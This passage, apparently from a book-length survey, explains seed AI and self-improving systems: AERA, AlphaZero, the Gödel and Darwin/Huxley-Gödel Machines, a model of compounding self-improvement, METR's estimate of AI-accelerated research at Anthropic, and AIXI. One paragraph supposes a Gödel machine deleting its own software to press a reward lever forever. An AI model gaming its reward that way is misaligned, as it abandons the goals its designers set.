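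The people appeared to each other as figures in a virtual room, with a table of objects between them. One acted as interviewer and the other as interviewee. S1 received the positions of their labelled body parts and the words that a speech recogniser picked out. Its seed contained

- four commands: move a hand, grab, release and point;
- some categories, such as colour, type of object and who was speaking;
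- a few models of what the commands do, for example that grabbing an object links it to the hand;
- a few goals, such as pleasing the interviewer, which S1 could detect when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question.

A model in AERA is a small rule that links two patterns. If the first pattern occurs, the system predicts the second. If the system wants the second, it makes the first a sub-goal. S1 builds new models when something surprises it, either because a prediction fails or because it reaches a goal unexpectedly. It looks back at what happened beforehand and guesses that an earlier event caused the later one. Most such guesses are poor, so each model has a reliability score:

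reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A model that has been right on its only prediction scores 1/2, and one that has been right nine times out of ten scores 9/11, or about 0.82. The system gives priority to reliable models and eventually deletes bad ones. It also learns which details to ignore. For example, if two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates both go to the university, it forms a version of the rule that leaves out the plate.

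In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres around the table. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns of the conversation, and then played either role without error. It had worked out that it could move an object by grabbing it and moving its hand, or get it moved by asking the other person. McCarthy had set a similar condition for a robot to pass Spelke's test honestly. The robot could start out knowing about collisions and hidden objects, but it had to combine the two itself.

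The second experiment used a vocabulary of 100 words, and the people discussed how to recycle things such as a glass bottle and an aluminium can. Nobody gave S1 a grammar. It watched for about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, roughly 480 times as long as in the first experiment, mainly because the sentences were much more complicated. Again it made no errors in either role. It also applied what it had learned to a new situation. It had seen an interviewer cut off an answer when time was running out. When a person deliberately gave long answers early in an interview, S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted.

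The score of zero errors comes from a narrow test. S1 watched two of its developers and then talked with one of them about the same subjects. Nivel and colleagues thought its skills would work with other people, but they did not test this. The surrounding equipment also solved some of the hardest problems for S1, which never had to discover that speech contains words or that a moving patch of colour is a hand, or to solve McCarthy's problem of inferring solid objects from flat images.

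Nivel and colleagues acknowledged that S1 had trouble with causes it could not observe, such as a magnet under the table, because it learned only from surprises. It also lacked the curiosity on McCarthy's list, so it could not form a hypothesis and run an experiment to test it. The team had tried random practice movements but left them out of S1 because the designers had to write goals for them by hand. They also said it was too early to know whether the method would scale up. They hoped AERA could learn many other tasks because its way of representing knowledge was not specific to any task, but both experiments were conversations about objects on a table.

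### AlphaZero, a seed that learned by playing

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, started with the rules of a game, a method of searching through possible moves and a neural network with random parameters (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It had no human games to study and no advice about strategy. DeepMind used the same design for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

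For any position, the network produces a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search uses these numbers to decide which lines of play to explore, and it returns its own probabilities, **π**. These are usually better than the network's because the search has looked ahead. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result, z. Training then changes the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the quantity

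(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network misjudges the result. If the player loses, a prediction of 0.2 makes the term (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44, while a prediction of −0.8 makes it 0.04. The second term is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third discourages very large parameters. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search then gives the network better moves to learn from.

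Silver and colleagues compared AlphaZero with the strongest programs for each game. The table shows how long AlphaZero trained before it overtook an existing program, and its result in a 100-game match after training.

| Game | Training time to overtake a strong program | Match opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
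| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero also discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself. But four hours is a misleading measure of how easily it learned. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 specialised chips, and one chip would have needed more than two years. By the time it overtook Stockfish, the network had trained on about 1.2 billion positions (300,000 batches of 4,096). A person who studied one position a second without sleeping would need 39 years. Lenat and Feigenbaum's ignorant learner does learn slowly, if we measure by experience instead of time.

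Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random parameters, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes the design as a general form of learning from a blank slate, though limited to three games, and points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The untrained design could learn any of the three games, and probably many similar ones, but each trained network could play only the game it was trained on.

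AlphaZero as built could not learn anything outside such games. Its search needs exact rules that predict the result of every move, a known set of legal moves and a clear score at the end. Poker is a problem because the players can't see each other's cards. Wiring a house is too, because no complete set of rules would let a program simulate every loose screw and hidden pipe. People can sometimes turn another problem into a suitable game, as DeepMind later did with the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, but then they do an important part of the work themselves.

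### Built-in knowledge and breadth

Comparing AlphaZero with Stockfish suggests that a system with less built-in knowledge can learn a wider range of tasks. Stockfish's programmers gave it detailed measures of pawn structure, king safety and other features of chess, none of which would help it play Go. DeepMind left such knowledge out of AlphaZero, and the same design learned three games. AlphaZero needed a huge amount of practice, which was feasible because a computer can play chess against itself very quickly.

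S1 could not have practised on that scale, because it learned from people talking at normal speed. At the 400 turns an hour of its second experiment, a billion turns of conversation would take 2.5 million hours. So its seed had to let it learn from far fewer examples, and the team helped by telling it what a hand was and how much to value "thank you". A seed for household or office work would face the same constraint unless it could learn from recordings, simulations or existing text.

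Some built-in knowledge barely limits the range of tasks a system can learn. The rule for moving a knight is useful only in chess, but the expectation that objects persist helps with wiring, cooking and setting bones. Even broadly useful assumptions can mislead a learner. A system that was certain nothing could be in two places at once might be slow to understand computer files. The no-free-lunch theorem implies more generally that an assumption which helps with some problems must hurt with others. A designer who wants a broad seed can therefore include a lot of knowledge, provided it holds for most of the tasks the system will meet and the system can revise it when it doesn't.

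AlphaZero was narrow for another reason. It contained hardly any knowledge about how to play, but it could learn only where someone could supply a perfect simulator and a final score. S1 needed neither and could in principle learn from any stream of events that its equipment could describe, but its developers tried it on only one kind of task. The two systems differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much a given piece of built-in knowledge narrows what a system can learn. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same learner several seeds and train each version on the same wide range of tasks.

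## How a system could improve its own ability to improve

AlphaZero's play improved with practice, but after a billion positions it was still adjusting its network with the formula it started with. S1 likewise built new models of conversation but never changed its procedure for building them. A system that could improve its own way of learning might learn each new thing faster than the last. How far this could go depends on how the system recognises that a change to itself is an improvement, and on how much each improvement helps it find the next.

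### The Gödel machine

The strictest way to recognise an improvement is to demand a mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

The machine has a single life, divided into time steps that end at step T, and it receives a reward r at each step. A robot might gain points for finding fuel and lose them for hitting a wall. The usual goal is to maximise utility, u, which is the total reward the machine can expect from now on:

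u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here E means the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

The starting software has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other, the proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites. It reasons from axioms, statements it takes to be true, which the designers supply. The axioms describe

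- what each instruction does to the machine's memory;
- what computations and actions cost, and what brings a reward;
- whatever the designers know about the environment, along with the rules of probability;
- the starting software, including the proof searcher;
- the goal.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own code.

A rewrite then happens in four steps:

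1. The searcher writes a candidate program and tries to build a proof about it, using only the axioms and valid rules of inference.
2. It checks whether the proof ends in the "target theorem", which states that u is higher if the machine switches to the candidate at a certain time than if it does not.
3. It checks that it can still make the switch by that time.
4. It hands control to the candidate, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

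If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. The target theorem accounts for this, so the machine switches only if it can prove that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that the machine will not accept a small improvement that would prevent a larger one later. But this holds only relative to the goal and the axioms. If the designers were wrong about the environment, a valid proof could still lead to a bad rewrite.

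The machine only needs to know which utility is higher, so it does not have to calculate either one exactly. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. An agent that wants to avoid hunger can show that it should leave for the shops now, without first working out the best route. Similarly, a machine that will run for another hundred years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

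However, higher utility does not always require more intelligence. If the machine could get the most reward by pressing one lever forever, it might delete its proof searcher and most of its other software. A designer who wanted a seed AI would therefore have to choose a goal that rewards broad ability.

The proof requirement also makes the machine impractical. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer ones less. If it builds these programs from ten basic instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets a share of 1 in 10²⁰. The searcher would need about 10²⁰ steps in total to run that program for one step, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. A good rewrite could make the search much faster, but the machine would first have to find that rewrite with the slow search.

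The machine also could not find proofs that many useful changes would help. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would miss some improvements. In practice, it matters more that a change's effect can depend on details nobody knows how to capture in axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes software. The tool seems bound to help, but it might confuse the program, depending on the task and how developers trained the underlying model.

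Schmidhuber replied that if a rewrite can't be proven useful, humans can't do much about it either. But engineers often improve things without proof, by trying a change and keeping it if it works. His own earlier "success-story algorithm" did something similar. It let a learner modify itself and periodically undid the modifications that had not been followed by faster reward.

### Whether self-improvement has a threshold

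Even a machine that recognised every improvement might run out of improvements to find. Hall asked whether there is some level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this hypothetical level "universality", by analogy with computers. Even a fairly simple computer can run any program that a more complex one can, given enough time and memory. A program below this level would improve for a while and then stop, as Lenat's AM and Eurisko did.

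Researchers had seen so many programs stall that some called unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall adds that animals learn too, but chimpanzees will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. He also points out that if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can presumably build another, but this could go on for ever without any of the machines being more intelligent than the first.

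Hall cites evolution as a counterexample. Like AM, it searches for new designs and builds on the ones it finds, so the number of possibilities to search grows as the designs become more complex. By this reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It did not, so there must be some way to keep the search manageable, though Hall could not say what it was.

Hall found the scientific community the most convincing example of a self-improving system. A single scientist has a limited memory, may become set in their ways and eventually dies, but the community keeps the results and can replace even its basic theories when they fail. Hall saw no limit to what the community could learn, and argued that anyone who could build one machine with human-level intelligence could build a community of them.

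Science shows that minds of a fixed design can keep learning for centuries if they write things down. It is less convincing as an example of self-improvement, because the number of scientists and their spending have also grown enormously. We therefore cannot infer from the growth of knowledge how much each discovery speeds up the next.

Hall did not expect a sudden explosion. He thought unlimited feedback would require many AIs at the level of research scientists, and that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He was wrong about the programmers, since AI now writes most of the code at some of the companies that develop it.

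The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), proposed a condition under which self-improvement would continue. His proportionality thesis is that a system that is more intelligent by some percentage is also better, by at least that percentage, at designing intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine that is 5 percent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, the machine can build a successor that is 5 percent more intelligent than itself, and the fifteenth machine will be about twice as intelligent as its human designers. However, nobody has a unit of intelligence in which "5 percent more" has a clear meaning. The thesis might also hold for the first few machines and fail for later ones.

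### A simple model of repeated gains

A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a system's first improvement to itself brings a gain g, and that each gain makes possible a further gain k times as large. The total is

g + kg + k²g + k³g + … = g/(1 − k), if k is less than 1

If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table shows what happens to a system that starts at 100 and first gains 20 points.

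| k | First four gains | Total gain in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 20, 3, 0.45, 0.07 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 20, 18, 16.2, 14.6 | 200 |
| 1 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 20, 22, 24.2, 26.6 | No limit |

The first row roughly matches Yampolskiy's example of a program that speeds up its own code. Its k is low because the faster version looks for the same optimisations as before and only finishes sooner. For k to be high, an improvement has to help the system find improvements it could not have found before.

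A system can thus improve its own ability to improve without an explosion. When k is 0.5, the later gains only double the effect of the first. When k is 0.9, they multiply it by ten, which would matter a great deal, but the improvement would still level off. If the gains compound like interest, the totals are larger, but the threshold for an explosion is still k = 1.

Early results may not show whether a system's k is above or below 1. After two rounds, a system with a k of 0.9 has gained 38 points and one with a k of 1.1 has gained 42, a difference that measurements of AI systems are rarely precise enough to detect. After twenty rounds, the gains are 176 and 1,146 points.

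In real systems, k probably isn't constant. It might fall as a system uses up the easy improvements, or rise as the system understands more of its own design. Hall's threshold would be the level of ability at which k reaches 1 and stays there. In Chalmers's thesis, k is at least 1 if we measure each gain as a percentage of the system's existing ability.

The model also measures time in rounds instead of years. If k were 1 and each round took two years, the system would gain 20 points every two years, and people would have time to respond. If each round took a day, it would gain 200 points in ten days.

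### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself, measures how well the new version performs, and records the result.

The system consists of coding agents, each made up of a frozen language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agents could rewrite the code but not the model's parameters.

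Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

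Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two collections of tasks. On SWE-bench, which consists of problems in existing software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the agents learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to try a task several times and choose the best attempt.

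The Polyglot result also shows why it is risky to trust the tests that guided the changes. The system chose its best agent using 50 tasks, and that agent scored 38.0 percent on them but 30.7 percent on the full collection. When a system picks the best of many candidates on a small test, some of the winner's advantage is luck.

To test whether self-improvement itself had helped, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, wrote all the changes. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The full system did better, which suggests that some of its later gains depended on earlier ones, as they would if k were above zero. The experiment does not show whether k was close to 1. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have kept improving, and a single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

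In another comparison, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version. It also did worse, because one bad change made the next good one harder to find. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The improvements carried over to other models and tasks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent's code scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench and the best agent's code scored 59.5 percent. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. But all of these tasks are programming, so the results are no evidence that the agents became better at learning anything else.

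Zhang and colleagues did not let the system change its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, so the part that directed the search never improved. They also assumed that agents with higher scores on programming tasks would be better at improving themselves, because rewriting an agent is a programming task.

### Scores as predictors of later improvement

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption and found it mostly wrong. Using the family trees of agents from completed runs, they compared the score the system had used to decide whether each agent should have children with the best score any of that agent's descendants later achieved.

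Researchers measured how well an agent's test score predicted its descendants' success in the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA. In SICA, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent with the best test results so far makes the next change. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean the score was no guide. Agents' scores therefore account for only about 7 to 19 percent of the differences in their descendants' success, which is the square of the correlations.

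Some agents with high scores had descendants that barely improved, while some with lower scores began productive lines. This is direct evidence that a more competent agent doesn't always have more potential to improve, even among agents that share an ancestor and do the same kind of programming work.

Wang and colleagues' system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore judges an agent by the pooled test results of all the agents in its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30 and its two children solve 24 and 21, while agent B solves 24 and its two children solve 30 and 33. A scores higher than B, at 50 percent against 40, but B's clade has 87 successes in 180 attempts against 75 for A's, so the system would be more likely to extend B's line.

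The table compares the three systems. All three started from the same agent, which scored 40 percent on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 20.3 percent on Polyglot. Each could attempt 800 tasks in total. The correlations for the Huxley-Gödel Machine use the clade's results, excluding those most directly tied to the answer. All the correlations give more weight to agents with more test results.

| System | Correlation with best descendant (SWE-bench, Polyglot) | Final SWE-bench score | Final Polyglot score | Processor hours on Polyglot |
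|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44, 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29, 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78, 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 |

The clade was a much better guide than the agent's own score, but using it had a smaller effect on the final agents. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine more clearly saved computing time, though part of the saving came from running many tests and rewrites in parallel.

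In a longer run with 8,000 attempts on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting system on 207 tasks from a related collection that it had never seen. It solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for its ancestor and 39.6 percent for a leading human-designed agent using the same language model. So the system roughly matched human designers at this one job, and about two-thirds of its improvement carried over to new tasks.

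The low correlations may understate the link between an agent's score and its descendants' success. A score from a few dozen tasks is partly luck, which weakens any correlation. The position of agents in the family tree also matters. The first agent has had no improvements, so its score is usually low, but every later success belongs to one of its descendants. In any run that makes progress, early agents therefore tend to have low scores but successful descendants. This lowers the correlation even if, within each generation, the better programmers have better descendants. Comparing agents only with others of the same generation would show how much of the mismatch remains.

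The first agent, however, fits the idea of a seed. It was the least able agent in its line, but all the others descended from it, and its own score did not show that potential. The clade measure cannot solve this problem for a new seed, because an agent without descendants can be judged only by its own results. Somebody has to let it develop for a while before the measure becomes useful.

"Potential" here refers only to how high an agent's descendants eventually score on the same kind of programming task, not to the range of tasks they could learn.

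Wang and colleagues prove a theorem connecting their measure to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true long-run value of each agent's clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. In both cases, the value of a change depends on the later changes it makes possible. The Gödel machine searches for a proof of that value before making the change, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the descendants that exist so far.

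### AI research at the leading laboratories

The largest attempt to use AI to improve AI is the ordinary work of AI companies. Their models are seeds only in the third sense of the term, an AI that is good at programming AI, because they are already highly competent and don't rewrite themselves. A frozen model helps staff build its successor, which then helps them build the next.

The most detailed outside study of this process is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the real figure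 could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in pace.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. Suppose half of a project's time is spent on work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half is spent waiting for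 experiments to finish. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the original time, so it goes less than twice as fast.

METR's estimate may overstate the speed-up because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones that have improved most. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up competitors.

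Even if the pace of research has doubled, we can't tell from that alone whether k is above 1. Suppose AI raised the pace from 1 to 2. If each increase makes possible another half as large, the pace then rises to 2.5 and 2.75 and levels off at 3. If each increase is instead one and a half times the last, the pace rises to 3.5, then 5.75, and keeps climbing. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

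Google DeepMind found no significant overall speed-up in AI research in its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, according to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). In the same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, because Gemini models were already helping to create the next version.

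Both statements could be true, since AI can do much of the work without making the whole process much faster. AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed over to it entirely rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September, but the other roughly 88 percent still needed human work.

DeepMind's index, based on 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This was about 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The two laboratories' results are closer than they appear from the headlines, because a 30 percent speed-up is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, and about six months of results may be too few to distinguish it from no speed-up.

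People at DeepMind still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, and found signs that it would soon contribute more by itself. While people do this work, k measures how well a whole laboratory improves itself, including its staff, budget and computers. k could be above 1 for the laboratory even if it were far below 1 for the models alone.

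## Whether any system could learn every task

Even a system that kept improving its own methods might never be able to learn some tasks. People often describe seed AI and AGI as systems that could learn "any task", and in December 2025 two leading AI researchers publicly disagreed about whether any system could.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his example of chess, which machines play far better than people because good play requires searching a huge tree of possible moves and people lack the memory for it.

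Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that, given enough time, memory and data, the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, meaning anything a computer program could do. He based this on the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and described both human brains and foundation models (large models trained on broad data) as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

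In the paper that proposed superhuman adaptable intelligence, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues answered that humans have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence as Hassabis describes it. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

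They also deny that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is objectively good at chess, since it is not hard to write a program that plays much better. This is a fair point about his level of play, but it hardly shows that he failed to learn the game. Whether someone can learn a task depends on the pass mark, and Carlsen would pass any test designed for humans but fail one designed for the best programs.

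Hassabis's argument has a gap too, because a system that can run any program may be unable to find the one it needs. A phone can run a strong chess program without having learned chess. To show that a system could learn anything computable, Hassabis would need a learning method that works on every computable task. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on a theorem that seems to rule out such a method.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

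According to the no-free-lunch theorem, any two learning methods perform equally well when we average their results over every possible problem.

Three switches control a lamp. Each switch can be up or down, which gives eight possible settings. A learner sees what the lamp does in five of them and has to predict the other three. The lamp could be on or off in each of those three, so there are eight possible sets of answers (2 × 2 × 2). Whatever the learner predicts, one of the eight sets agrees with all three predictions, three sets agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. The average number of correct predictions is

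(1 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 12/8 = 1.5

If every set of answers is equally likely, the five examples contain no information about the other three. A learner that studies the examples carefully therefore averages 1.5 out of 3, the same as one that tosses a coin or one that predicts the opposite of whatever the examples suggest.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system could be good at everything computable. They also put this in terms of energy, saying that a system that divided a finite amount among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This argument applies only to a system that must prepare for every task in advance, whereas a learner can wait to see which task it gets. The school-leaver, for example, can start on wiring without first dividing her four years among all the trades.

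The theorem also depends on giving every possible problem the same weight. There are 256 ways the lamp could respond to the eight settings (2⁸), most of them unlike ordinary wiring. Suppose the learner assumes that only one switch works the lamp, which comes on either when that switch is up or when it is down. That leaves six possibilities. Any two of them agree in at most four of the eight settings, so five examples always identify the right one, and the learner then gets all three predictions right. The theorem still holds, so the learner must average fewer than 1.5 correct predictions in the other 250 cases, but its average there is only slightly lower, at about 1.46.

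Chollet made the general version of this reply in a passage quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020). The theorem assumes that problems are drawn uniformly from all possible problems, but our universe's particular laws of physics do not produce problems that way. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argued that fairly small neural networks succeed partly because physics favours simple patterns, such as things mostly affecting what is near them. A learner could therefore do well on every problem likely to arise in our universe, even if it did no better than chance when averaged over all conceivable problems. The theorem allows for such a learner but does not show that one exists.

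### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already proposed a measure that gives simple problems more weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

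The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
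- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose a specialist earns the full reward in one environment that takes 30 bits to describe, and nothing in any other. It scores 2⁻³⁰, or about a billionth. A crude learner that earns half the reward in a single five-bit environment scores 1/64, about 17 million times as much. By similar reasoning, Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score lower than a very simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one.

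Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it can get a high score only by learning. A seed AI could therefore do well on this measure, while built-in skill at one complicated task would add almost nothing to the score.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for favouring simple ones, which is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Some weighting is unavoidable, however. Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, and the lamp example shows that equal weights make learning useless even when the number is finite.

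The choice of reference computer causes a more practical problem. If its programming language had a one-word command for chess, chess would count as a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter reply that switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to an environment's complexity. This number is the length of a program that lets one computer imitate the other, and they expect it to be small. But even 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which might easily reverse the ranking of two agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, acknowledges that the choice may matter in practice.

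### AIXI, the ideal learner

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter designed. It works as follows:

1. It begins by treating every computable environment as possible, and considers simpler ones more likely.
2. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them well and lowers the probability of the others.
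3. It works out the possible futures that could follow each action, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI is in effect a perfect seed. It starts with no knowledge of chess or wiring, only a preference for simple explanations, and it explores when it expects the information to be useful later. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning method, so we should compare it with an untrained network and its training procedure rather than with a trained model.

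Even so, AIXI would not succeed at everything. It has the best weighted average performance over all environments, but other agents can beat it in particular ones. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note, and one who answers no loses it. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be answering yes every time, but a yes to that note gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might do better.

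No agent, however intelligent, can master every environment in a single life. An agent might face two doors, one leading to a reward and the other ending the game for good. The left door is safe in one environment and the right door is safe in another. Because the agent has no information when it chooses, it cannot be sure of succeeding in both. It could learn which door was safe only if it could try again or if somebody told it.

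AIXI also cannot exist as a program. To find an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, a program would have to rule out every shorter description. Some of these candidates run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. There is therefore no general way to rule out that a shorter candidate will eventually produce the right output.

Some quantities that cannot be computed exactly can still be approached by a program that keeps revising its answer. The answer eventually gets as close as we like to the right one, though we never know when it is close enough. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI cannot be approached even in this way. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and a program may never be able to establish that they are tied. They found that a program could approach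 a modified AIXI, which accepts any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best and calculates future rewards slightly differently.

That result does not provide a practical learner. Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force approximations to AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power to improve steadily. They also suggest that training a huge network to predict vast and varied data can be seen as a limited approximation to how AIXI predicts. This gives Hassabis's claim about foundation models some theoretical support. But they call the argument incomplete and note that current models still struggle with continual learning, tasks with very long contexts, and robust planning.

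### How many functions a brain can represent

LeCun had argued against human generality well before the dispute, using an example that Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random order, all the signals would still arrive, but LeCun is certain that the patient would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to others nearby, which suits input where neighbouring signals are related, but after the operation signals from neighbouring points in a scene would reach widely separated parts of the cortex.

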